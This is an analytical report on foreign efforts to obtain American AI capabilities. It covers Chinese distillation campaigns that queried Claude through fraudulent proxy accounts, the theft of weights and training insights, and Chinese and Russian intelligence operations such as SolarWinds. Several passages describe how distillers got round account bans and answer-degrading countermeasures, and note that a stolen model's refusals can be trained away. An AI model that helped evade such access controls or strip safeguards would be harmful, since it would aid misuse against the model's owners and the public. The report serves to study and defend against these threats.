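During training, the student receives a problem and the beginning of the teacher's answer, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software then adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's next token more likely. The usual measure of error for one token is −ln(p), where p is the probability the student assigned to the teacher's token. The error is 2.3 if p is 10 per cent and 0.7 if p is 50 per cent. Training lowers the average error over millions or billions of tokens. The student keeps its own architecture, and the process does not require the teacher's weights.

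CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, describes two further uses for the teacher: cleaning training data by finding errors and duplicates, and grading the student's work. Arithmetic is easy to check, but judging whether a student has correctly translated a large program into another programming language takes a very capable grader. A student trained on graded attempts learns from its own solutions, so it does more than imitate the teacher.

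### The campaigns Anthropic counted

Laboratories routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and in February 2026 it accused three Chinese developers of getting round the ban. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

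| Developer | Exchanges | What it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use |

The developers bought access to Claude from proxy services, which resell it through large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' questions with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it. Anthropic released a new Claude model while MiniMax was still collecting answers, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to that model.

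Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses and technical details of the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It published its conclusions but not the records behind them. It also competes with these companies and used the same post to argue for limits on chip exports to China. But other American companies have reported similar activity. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' answers and had found ways around its restrictions, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its model's reasoning but did not say who ran it.

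Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. That is roughly 0.7 to 1.8 terabytes of text, about as much data as the weights of a large model, and all of it was obtained through the service open to ordinary customers. If all the tokens were output from one of Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet models, at $15 per million, they would have cost $2 million to $6 million, compared with nearly $200 million to train Gemini Ultra.

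Even a third of this text would be about 8 to 21 times the 6.4 billion tokens that DeepSeek is thought to have used to fine-tune its R1 model on worked examples, not "orders of magnitude" more, as CNAS says. DeepSeek was responsible for less than 1 per cent of the exchanges. If its exchanges were average in length, it collected between one and four billion tokens from the accounts Anthropic found, which is less than R1's fine-tuning set. The figures are much stronger evidence about MiniMax and Moonshot than about DeepSeek, the company most people associate with distillation.

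### Washington's accusations

PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026) reports that on 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, published a memo accusing foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation. Kratsios acknowledged that the copies do not match the full capabilities of the originals, but said foreign companies could sell them for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Distillation requires only an account that can query the model, not a break-in, although the newspaper wrote that the distillers were "cracking into" American networks.

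The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) went into far more detail on 8 September, in advisory AA26-251A on distillation by Chinese companies. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. They also list the American models each company used. Moonshot, for example, allegedly trained Kimi K3 partly on answers from Claude Fable 5.

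The agencies also call DeepSeek's training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that DeepSeek itself said the figure covered only the final training run, not the research before it.

Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It says DeepSeek collected data for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of sources includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Neither can have helped to train the original R1, released in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but then their dates are wrong. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use. These problems don't undermine the main accusation, which fits what the companies reported, but they are a reason not to rely on the advisory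 for exactly which models were used to train which others.

The agencies say only that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that the agencies allege awareness rather than direction, and hedge even that. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* goes further, describing the practice as "tacitly encouraged" by political leaders. A government can know about and benefit from its companies' actions without ordering them, so the advisory is evidence about Chinese developers but provides little evidence about Chinese intelligence services.

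### China's reply and the charge of hypocrisy

China's foreign ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears". Its spokesperson Mao Ning said China's AI was the result of "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) notes that the ministry did not respond to the allegations against individual companies or dispute the account of how they disguised their requests. None of the six companies had answered The Next Web's questions either, which isn't an admission but leaves the specific claims unrebutted.

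American laboratories face a similar complaint about their own training data. CyberScoop notes that artists, authors and media organisations are suing them for training on copyrighted work without permission. Just Security, which favours sanctions on the Chinese developers, accepts that any serious case against distillation has to deal with this objection. The objection weakens the moral case against the distillation campaigns, since both sides have learned from other people's work without asking, but it has no bearing on whether the campaigns happened. The Chinese developers also allegedly used false accounts to get round a ban. That is a real difference, but it concerns how they obtained the models' answers rather than whether they were entitled to learn from them.

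The law is also unsettled, because no court has established that a model's answers are trade secrets. Prosecutors might find it easier to bring charges over the false credentials, but they would struggle to arrest anyone in China. A distiller in Shanghai mostly risks losing an account, whereas an engineer who takes documents from Google could face up to 15 years in prison on each count of economic espionage.

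Distillers risk getting bad data. The three agencies advised American companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training. The Next Web objects that wrongly suspected customers would get worse answers without knowing it. According to the advisory, distillers test the quality of the answers to detect such countermeasures.

### What a distilled model lacks

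Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much distillation has helped them. CNAS explains that to measure this, researchers would have to train the same Chinese model with and without the distilled data, but they have neither the starting model nor the data. Chinese models come closer to American ones on coding tests than on abstract puzzles. This might mean that coding skill is easy to distil, or that Chinese developers concentrated on coding because it is useful.

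CNAS also argues that companies in such a competitive market would be making a remarkable mistake if distillation were not benefiting them. That is a fair inference, but it doesn't show that the gains are large, because even a modest improvement would justify buying the answers if they cost a few million dollars.

A distiller can learn only from what the teacher model outputs. If Claude refuses to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, the distiller gets only the refusal, even if the knowledge is in the weights. The distilled model may also lack the teacher's safeguards, as Anthropic warns, because a developer who wants coding skill has no need to copy the refusals.

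A company that distills American models can also do its own research, and distillation leaves it more computing power for that because American machines have generated part of its training data. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us," but that would be true only of a company that did nothing but imitate.

### Why a laboratory can't lock up its know-how

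A laboratory can keep its weights on a small number of guarded machines, but it can't confine algorithmic insights in the same way, because people throughout the organisation need them for their work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a training method which exists as code, in documents and in people's memories can be stolen by hacking, by taking documents or by skilfully drawing it out of someone in conversation. For this reason, they did not try to match each type of insight with its own protection.

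Their list of 44 ways to steal insights includes many that would only be a first step towards stealing weights. For example, a camera pointed at a whiteboard can capture the idea behind a model but not a trillion weights. The laboratory's own AI tools are another weak point, because a coding assistant with access to all the company's code might suggest a secret technique to an engineer who isn't supposed to know about it.

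Some know-how is short enough for an engineer to pass on in a single sentence, so a spy might need to remember very little. For example, DeepMind reported in 2022 that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text, and would do better with about 20 tokens of text for each weight. Its 70-billion-weight model, trained this way, beat its 280-billion-weight model, which had used about the same computing power.

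Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. Their main recommendation is to divide information so that few people know the whole of any secret. But researchers make slower progress when they can't discuss their work with each other. Some insights also become public when a product is released. Once a company sells a model that visibly reasons before it answers, its rivals know the approach works and can try to reproduce it without a spy.

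### What an insight is worth

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that better algorithms have tripled each year what developers can do with the same computing power, while the computing power used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. Together, these increase effective computing power fifteenfold a year. Algorithms account for about 40 per cent of that growth on a logarithmic scale (ln 3 ÷ ln 15 = 0.41).

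Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, gives algorithms a larger share, writing in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The two accounts may not conflict, because the tripling comes from models built between 2012 and 2023 and algorithms may have become more important since. If Kaplan is right about the recent period, know-how, rather than any single model, is the best target for a country that wants its laboratories to catch up.

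A thief who steals a method still needs chips to train a model with it. Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because laboratories use it to find out which ideas work. Stealing the method spares the thief the computing power that the laboratory used on failed experiments.

A developer with fewer chips may also get less out of the same method. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. Mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each token, might make a small training run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. This difference would matter a great deal to a start-up but probably much less to the largest Chinese developers, which already train models with trillions of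 weights.

Insights can keep their value through several generations of models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback. A spy who had learned the method before its inventors published it would not have obtained a model, but could have made every later model more useful.

### The case for stealing weights

Stolen weights include abilities that the owner hides from customers, and the thief can train away the model's refusals. The thief can also distil the model without limits, because no one will close the account or hide the model's reasoning. The thief can see the probability the model gives to every possible token, not only the text it produces. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, warned that Chinese developers could distil a stolen model into smaller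 ones that need fewer chips.

Unreleased models are the strongest reason to steal weights. Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than the ones they sell, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen anonymous sources. Some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for more than 150 years.

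Distillers can't send questions to a model that has no customers. Hackers inside the laboratory might use it there until someone noticed, but they would need the weights to have their own copy. Mills also reports a debate inside both companies about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies did, distillers would have only older models to query, and stealing weights would become more attractive to a state that wanted the newest.

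### How quickly stolen weights lose their value

Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, according to Just Security, and PBS reported in April 2026 that the gap was narrowing. A Chinese developer that stole the best model on public sale could therefore expect to match it with its own model within about seven months, or sooner. A stolen unreleased model would stay ahead of the developer's own models for longer.

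The pace of improvement has recently increased. OpenAI published the prediction error of 13 of its base models (models before reinforcement learning and other later training) on some of its own code. This error is the average −ln(p), which distillation also reduces. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. At the new rate, a base model stolen six months ago would have an error 0.078 higher than a current one, a gap that used to take three and a half years to develop. But the new rate is based on less than a year of models from one laboratory, and Kaplan points out that the measure leaves out what models gain from reinforcement learning.

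A stolen model's age matters most to a company that has to sell it against newer ones. A model that can find flaws in a power station's software can still find them a year later if nobody has fixed them. An intelligence service may be satisfied with last year's best model if the alternative is a weaker one that refuses to help.

The weights also don't show how to build a successor, because they don't reveal the training data, the order of the training or the failed experiments. When the model is out of date, the thief has to steal another or catch up by other means. This limitation matters less as models get better at AI research, one of the fields where Mills's sources reported rapid advances, because a laboratory that stole such a model could use it to develop the next one.

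The number of chips a thief needs to run a stolen model depends on what the thief wants to do with it. The weights of a one-terabyte model would fit in the memory of 13 Nvidia H100s, which hold 80 gigabytes each, though running the model takes some additional memory. Serving the public takes far more chips. At RAND's 2024 estimate of at most half a cent per thousand tokens, a chatbot that produced 10,000 tokens a day for each of 100 million users would cost up to $1.8 billion a year to run. A hacking unit with 1,000 AI agents, each producing ten million tokens a day, would cost up to about $18 million a year. A shortage of chips could keep a Chinese company from building a mass-market product on stolen weights, but it would not stop an intelligence service from using them in secret.

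## How do China's services pursue foreign AI?

China gathers foreign technology through two civilian ministries, its armed forces, and many private firms and individuals who may or may not be acting on orders. In 2021 an American jury convicted an officer of the Ministry of State Security (MSS) of trying to steal aircraft-engine secrets, so the MSS clearly targets foreign companies. No public prosecution has yet proved that a Chinese service directed a theft from an AI laboratory.

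### Who does what

The MSS has its headquarters in Beijing and offices in every province, which run their own foreign operations. Xu Yanjun, the officer convicted in 2021, worked for the Jiangsu office. American prosecutors have accused officers in the Hainan office of running hackers through a front company. Several offices could therefore take an interest in the same laboratory, each with its own contractors.

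The Ministry of Public Security, China's national police, also operates abroad. *Taking a Bigger Byte* (Lin, 2026) is testimony to a US congressional commission by the head of a company that makes hacking tools. According to Lin, the Ministry of State Security (MSS) tends to seek foreign intelligence and long, quiet access to networks, while the police more often pursue the Communist Party's critics overseas and buy much of their hacking from contractors.

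In April 2024 China's military dissolved its Strategic Support Force, which had combined space, cyber and electronic warfare since 2015, and split its work among three bodies. The Cyberspace Force took over hacking and probably most of the military's signals intelligence, the Aerospace Force runs satellites, and the Information Support Force looks after the military's own networks. Military hackers used to steal commercial secrets too. In 2014 the United States charged five officers with hacking American companies, including the nuclear firm Westinghouse. Most analysts think the Ministry of State Security has since taken over much of this commercial theft, which makes it more likely than the military to target an AI laboratory, though the military has its own uses for a stolen model.

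The Korea Daily's *China AI Espionage* (2026) reports a European intelligence agency's estimate that the two ministries and military intelligence have about 600,000 staff combined. That figure includes security as well as intelligence personnel, and many of them presumably work inside China. Lin repeats a 2024 statement by Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, that Chinese hackers would outnumber the bureau's cyber staff by at least fifty to one even if those staff worked only on China. Neither figure measures how many people target AI companies.

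### Hacking for hire

In February 2024 someone anonymously published more than 500 internal files from i-Soon, a Chinese company that sold hacking services to the state. They included contracts, sales material and staff chats. Most of i-Soon's customers were police bureaus, but it also worked for the MSS and the military. Its targets were largely Asian governments, telephone companies and the party's critics. The New York Times reported that one local government paid less than $15,000 for access to the website of Vietnam's traffic police. i-Soon's employees complained about their low pay.

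In March 2025 American prosecutors charged eight i-Soon employees and two police officers. They allege that the company sometimes broke into networks at a bureau's request and sometimes did so on its own initiative before looking for a buyer. It allegedly sold or offered stolen data to at least 43 bureaus of the two ministries and charged $10,000 to $75,000 per e-mail inbox. Lin points to similar charges, announced the same day, against hackers linked to the group APT27.

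Under this arrangement, tracing an attack on an AI laboratory to a firm like i-Soon would not show whether a bureau had ordered it or the firm had expected to find a customer later. A contractor that depends on small contracts is also unlikely to steal model weights, because doing so may take months of quiet work. It could more easily steal an engineer's e-mail or a folder of code, which many bureaus would want to buy.

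### Paying for talent and research

China also recruits openly. Its best-known talent programme, the Thousand Talents Plan, began in 2008 and offered scientists abroad well-paid posts, research money and housing. Provinces and cities run similar programmes. Joining one is generally legal, and many participants simply moved to a better job. Recruitment becomes a means of theft when an applicant's employer's secrets are the main thing they have to offer.

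Xiaorong You, a chemist who had worked for Coca-Cola, stole formulas for the coatings inside drinks cans to set up a business in China, and used the project to apply for Thousand Talents funding. A jury convicted her of economic espionage in 2021. Linwei Ding also applied to a talent plan, in Shanghai, while he had Google's documents. In cases like these, no intelligence officer has to tell applicants what to steal, because they decide for themselves what to bring in return for the advertised reward.

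But a link to a talent programme is weak evidence by itself. In January 2022 American prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology professor accused of hiding ties to China, after concluding that they could not prove the charges.

The MSS can also pay for research without employing the researcher. On 30 September 2026 MI5, Britain's domestic security service, published an alert about the China General Technology Research Institute. More than 100 academics in Britain had contributed to projects the institute funded, on subjects including AI, cybersecurity and ways of hiding messages, according to *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* (2026). MI5 said the institute's main purpose was to fund research that improves the MSS's ability to spy. China's embassy called the allegations "imaginary and purely fabricated".

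MI5 thought many of the academics might not have known whom they were helping, according to The Korea Daily. If MI5 is right, the MSS wants AI for its own operations as well as for Chinese industry, and can get some of it by commissioning the work.

### The duty to assist

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, passed in 2017, requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with law". Article 10 allows the intelligence services to operate abroad as well as at home. Lin notes that a broader National Security Law from 2015 also imposes duties of assistance.

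Analysts disagree about how much Article 7 compels an engineer in San Francisco. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a Washington think tank founded by former officials of the first Trump administration, reads it most broadly. In his testimony to a House committee, *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (2026), he argues that it leaves Chinese researchers at American laboratories "little choice but to comply". He adds that about 38 per cent of top AI researchers at American institutions took their first degree in China, and infers that most of them are Chinese nationals.

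Others read the National Intelligence Law more narrowly. Article 7 sets no penalty for declining to help, and elsewhere the law punishes obstructing intelligence work with up to 15 days' detention, unless the act is also a crime. Li Keqiang, then China's premier, said in 2019 that making companies spy abroad would be inconsistent with Chinese law. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, objected that the legal text doesn't limit what the Communist Party can do in practice. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School, who thinks people often overstate Article 7, has also argued that the government's power to compel help doesn't come from the article's wording.

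Clarke and Daum are right to look beyond the statute. An officer can threaten an engineer's parents in Nanjing without invoking Article 7, and the threat works just as well if the engineer has become an American citizen. The Korea Daily reports that two men accused of working for the MSS in the United States said after their arrest that they had not been free to refuse the ministry. Their claim is plausible, though defendants have an obvious reason to make it. A person's vulnerability to this pressure depends on whether the state has leverage over them, which a share of university degrees can't measure.

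### Why China wants foreign AI

China's government announced in 2017 that it meant to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Lin reports that American intelligence agencies think it is using "licit and illicit" means to get there. In a September 2026 article, translated by Cowhig (2026) in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, MSS head Chen Yixin describes AI as the main arena of global technological competition and calls for self-reliance and for mobilising resources across the whole country. The article is good evidence that Chen ranks AI very highly, but it doesn't set out a plan to steal foreign AI.

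The main obstacle is chips. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and China still trails in making its own despite spending more than $100 billion on advanced semiconductors in recent years, according to The Korea Daily. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026) cites an estimate that all Chinese organisations together own a fifth as much AI computing power as Google alone, and that dozens of developers and universities share it. A United Nations figure in The Korea Daily is more favourable to China, giving it 15 per cent of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and the United States 75 per cent. The two don't conflict, because the UN figure covers only the largest machines.

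A shortage of chips makes finished weights attractive because the training is already done, and research secrets attractive because they help developers do more with the chips they have. China has plenty of engineers who could use either. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek already train and run models with more than a trillion weights, so they would not need unfamiliar systems to run a stolen model of that size.

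These companies might still prefer not to use a stolen model. Both publish the weights of their own models, and if they released a stolen one that way, its owner could examine it and might recognise it. An intelligence service or military unit that kept the model secret would avoid that risk. Lin lists writing code for cyber operations, answering commanders' questions and producing propaganda among the military uses of language models, and none of these requires a public product.

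### Could China run a stolen frontier model?

China almost certainly has enough chips to run a stolen frontier model for its intelligence services and military. DeepSeek reported in March 2025 that its service had produced 168 billion tokens in 24 hours, using an average of about 1,800 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. That is roughly 93 million tokens per chip per day.

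At that rate, a hacking unit whose 1,000 AI agents together produced ten billion tokens a day would need about 110 chips. A stolen frontier model might need more computing per token than DeepSeek's did, so the last column assumes ten times as much.

| Use | Tokens per day | Chips, model like DeepSeek's | Chips, ten times as demanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hacking agents | 10 billion | 110 | 1,100 |
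| Chatbot with 100 million users | 1 trillion | 11,000 | 110,000 |

DeepSeek's chips also processed about 3.6 input tokens for every output token, and agents that search large amounts of code would process more input, so the first row could be several times too low. Even a few thousand chips would be a small part of what a large Chinese company owns.

Legal chip sales make it easier to run a stolen model. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the proceeds. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a standard eight-chip server could hold a one-terabyte model, which would take 13 H100s.

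Smuggling adds to China's supply of chips, though nobody has published a reliable total. The Korea Daily reports evidence that large quantities of Nvidia chips reached China illicitly. It also cites an American non-profit's report, which found signs that DeepSeek and Moonshot used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are newer than the H200, despite the export controls. Those chips may not have been smuggled into China, because Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad.

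The same newspaper cites a Reuters analysis of Chinese data-centre projects involving restricted Nvidia chips, with budgets of more than 23 billion yuan, or roughly $3 billion. At an assumed $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server and building, that would pay for about 60,000 chips. The budgets don't show how many chips were delivered, but even a fiftieth of that number, about 1,200, could run the hacking unit on the more demanding model.

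Export controls are therefore a weak defence against the secret use of stolen weights, though they do much more to limit training and mass-market services. More chips in China would also help its developers build better models themselves, so they would gain less from stealing one.

### The case for a state campaign, and what courts have found

Mahmood argues that distillation, theft and possible future sabotage are parts of a "coordinated campaign" by Chinese developers, supported by the party's security apparatus. He expects the campaign to escalate. If Beijing brought its AI companies under state control, their researchers could tell the intelligence services exactly which secrets to look for. He also argues that Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones by a few months because their developers repeatedly distil the newest American model and then release their own.

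A steady gap could have other causes, though. Chinese developers read the same published research as everyone else, learn from new products what is possible, and work with fewer chips. Distillation by a company also isn't evidence that the state ordered it, and even the American agencies' advisory did not allege that.

Mahmood's best evidence on theft comes from another industry. Xu Yanjun ran an operation against American and French aviation companies from about 2013 to 2018. He invited a GE Aviation engineer to give a talk at a Chinese university, paid his expenses, and later asked for a list of the files on his work laptop. By then the company and the FBI were helping the engineer to reply. Belgian police arrested Xu in 2018 when he travelled to Belgium to meet the engineer. Xu had also used a French engine maker's employees in China to plant malware on a colleague's computer. In 2022,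 MI5 described him as part of a "prolific" MSS network that targeted aerospace.

Prosecutors in the aviation case could prove state direction because they had an identified officer, his messages and his requests for particular information. The operation also combined recruitment with hacking, and a service might use the same combination against an AI laboratory. It would be surprising if a ministry that put so much effort into fan blades had ignored AI, and Mahmood says similar campaigns against the AI industry are "no doubt underway". That inference is reasonable, but the aviation case can't show how many such campaigns there are or whether any has succeeded.

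Mahmood's account of the Ding case goes beyond the public evidence. He writes that Ding collaborated with Chinese intelligence officers, and he told Congress that an encounter with them had sparked the thefts. He cites the Department of Justice's announcement, but it mentions no such officers and supports only the narrower claim that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese state. That claim fits a message Mahmood quotes from a Chinese chat group, in which Ding wrote that "we just need to replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform and then adapt it to China's conditions.

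| Claim | Best public evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The MSS directs theft from foreign companies | Xu's conviction | Proved in court |
| An engineer stole AI secrets meaning to benefit the Chinese state | Ding's conviction | Proved in court |
| Chinese state hackers have tried to break into an AI laboratory | OpenAI's report on a group called SweetSpecter | Company attribution |
| The Chinese state directed a successful theft from an AI laboratory | Inference from motive and past behaviour | Unproved |

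OpenAI said that a hacking group called SweetSpecter, which it believed was based in China, sent its employees e-mails carrying malware in 2024. The company said its security systems blocked those sent to work addresses. The attempt is closer to state hacking of an AI laboratory than the Ding case is, but OpenAI did not publish evidence of who ordered it, and the e-mails could have been meant to collect information other than model secrets.

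State direction and private initiative can also overlap. Martin Thorley, a researcher quoted in The Guardian's *‘Countries are now forced to confront it’*, describes a "latent network" of companies and organisations in Britain that advance the party's interests. He says the party doesn't micromanage them but can get what it wants when it chooses to. This would explain why prosecutors find many ambitious individuals but few written orders. The theory is hard to test because outsiders can't tell whether a company that has never received an instruction is waiting for one.

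### Beijing's position

China denies stealing foreign technology and presents itself as the target. In his September 2026 article, Chen Yixin cited Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. He warned that some countries could now find software flaws quickly and in large numbers, putting China's critical infrastructure at risk. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) notes that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China or discuss China's own offensive operations.

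In the article, Chen first raised a political concern, that hostile forces could use AI to spread rumours and stir up discontent cheaply. He also criticised American export controls and "closed-source ecosystems", and called AI an "international public good". The fear of American hacking is reasonable given what models like Mythos can do, but the same abilities would also give his ministry a reason to want a copy of one.

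The MSS regularly warns the public about foreign spies. In June 2026 the ministry said such spies were paying people recruited online to take photographs and measurements at military and technology exhibitions, according to Global Times' *Foreign espionage agencies recruit individuals in China through paid photography* (2026). It said analysts could piece together a secret from many harmless-looking details. Global Times is a party newspaper and the warning gave no names by which to check it, but American counterintelligence officers give much the same advice.

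That month the ministry also warned about grey-market services that relay Chinese users' questions to foreign AI models, because it was worried about leaks and illegal trading in data (Jiang, *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*, 2026). Services of this kind also gave Chinese developers the access to Claude that Anthropic complained about. In September China's internet regulator was reportedly investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' requests to Claude (InternetUA, *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям*, 2026, citing Gizmodo). The investigation is some evidence against the idea that the state closely directs everything these companies do, though it concerns data leaving China and doesn't show that Beijing objects to distillation.

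China has also restricted its own AI experts' movements. In March 2025 it reportedly advised AI executives not to visit the United States, partly because it feared leaks and staff poaching, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. By May 2026 leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that some have had to hand their passports to their employers.

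Under published rules, companies investing abroad have faced limits on sending technical staff to other countries since July 2026, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. Since 15 September, the government has been able to stop citizens from leaving if they endanger industrial or technological security by breaking technology-export rules. Someone who commits a crime abroad that endangers national security can be barred from leaving again for six months to three years after returning. The internet regulator said the rules were aimed at people involved in illegal activity and would not affect ordinary travellers, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026).

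Later that month Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission, even for short trips. 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*, a Taiwanese summary of that report, adds that this isn't a blanket ban and that it was unclear how many families were affected. The restrictions make it harder for a foreign service to approach a Chinese researcher at a conference, or for an American company to hire one. They also keep at home some of the people best able to get secrets from foreign colleagues.

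## How does the threat from Russia differ?

Russia's best hackers are about as skilled as China's, but Russia's AI industry is much smaller, so its companies could do less with a stolen model. Russia is also fighting a war, which gives its intelligence services more urgent targets. Those services have a longer record than China's of destroying computer systems and leaking stolen files, so they might want a model for uses that require few chips and no commercial product.

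### The three services

The SVR, which took over the foreign branch of the Soviet KGB in 1991, posts officers abroad as diplomats and has sent others to live for years under invented identities. It also runs hackers. In December 2020 the Dutch government expelled two Russians with diplomatic passports. AIVD, the Dutch intelligence service, said one was an SVR officer who had a network of sources in Dutch high-tech companies and wanted information on AI, semiconductors and nanotechnology. The SVR was therefore collecting intelligence on AI before ChatGPT's release, though AIVD did not say that any of the sources worked on frontier models.

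The GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, carries out sabotage as well as spying. In April 2018 the Dutch expelled four of its officers, who had parked a car full of Wi-Fi interception equipment beside the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. American prosecutors have charged a civilian with helping the GRU destroy Ukrainian government systems and data just before the 2022 invasion (Justice Department, *Russian National Charged for Conspiring with Russian Military Intelligence*). They later charged five GRU officers too, and said the hackers had also targeted 26 NATO countries (Justice Department, *Five Russian GRU Officers And One Civilian Charged*).

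The FSB works mainly inside Russia but also hacks and runs agents abroad. Prosecutors say Callisto, a group linked to the FSB, broke into accounts at a British think tank in 2018, and that material from those accounts reached the press before the 2019 British election (Justice Department). In another case, they accused FSB officers of secretly funding candidates for local office in the United States (Justice Department).

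Russia also hires contractors. In 2026 American prosecutors charged Denis Obrezko. They say he worked for the FSB from 2012 to 2017 and then joined a technology firm that hacked for the state. ThePrint reports that the FBI identified at least 11 American companies in the case and the alleged victims included a cloud software company. CyberScoop connects the campaign to Void Blizzard, which Microsoft had already described as Russian state-sponsored.

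### SolarWinds

SolarWinds, a Texas company, makes software that organisations use to monitor their own networks. The SVR hid malicious code in its updates, so customers installed the code themselves. The fullest official account is GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by the auditors of the US Congress. The operation had five stages:

1. The hackers got into SolarWinds' network, as early as January 2019 according to its chief executive. GAO (2021) had earlier dated the start to September 2019.
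2. They put test code into a product called Orion, and in February 2020 added the malicious code.
3. Customers could download the altered updates from late March to early June.
4. On a customer's machine the code did nothing for about two weeks, then collected information about the system and sent it to the hackers.
5. The hackers chose the victims they wanted and installed more tools there.

SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received an altered update, but that the hackers went on to compromise fewer than 100. Nine federal agencies were among those compromised. Leaving the other customers alone made discovery less likely, and a security company found the first evidence only in November 2020, when the hackers had already been inside some networks for months. GAO notes that they could have done far more destructive things with their access, but their main purpose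 was espionage.

Microsoft was one of the victims. The hackers viewed source code for parts of Azure, its cloud service, including parts that handle security and identity, according to Redmondmag's *Solorigate Attackers Saw Microsoft Code* (2021). They were looking for secrets such as passwords, which Microsoft said the code did not contain. Help Net Security reported that they also downloaded code from a small number of repositories. In its final update, Microsoft (2021) said it had found no evidence that they reached customer data or the systems that run its services.

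An AI laboratory could receive a software update that the SVR had tampered with, as about 18,000 organisations did in 2020. Monitoring software is a particularly good target for such tampering because it has to connect to so many machines. The SVR would then have to decide whether the laboratory was worth pursuing among the many recipients.

### Microsoft's e-mail

The SVR later broke into Microsoft by guessing a password. In late November 2023 its hackers, whom Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard, tried common passwords on a limited number of accounts. The attempts were hard to spot because there were few of them and they came through home internet connections that ordinary people were also using. One password worked on an old test account that did not have multi-factor authentication.

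The hackers used that account to reach an old test application that still had extensive permissions in Microsoft's corporate network, then used the application to give themselves access to mailboxes (Microsoft, 2024). They read the e-mail of senior executives and of staff in the cybersecurity and legal departments. At first they were looking for what Microsoft knew about them.

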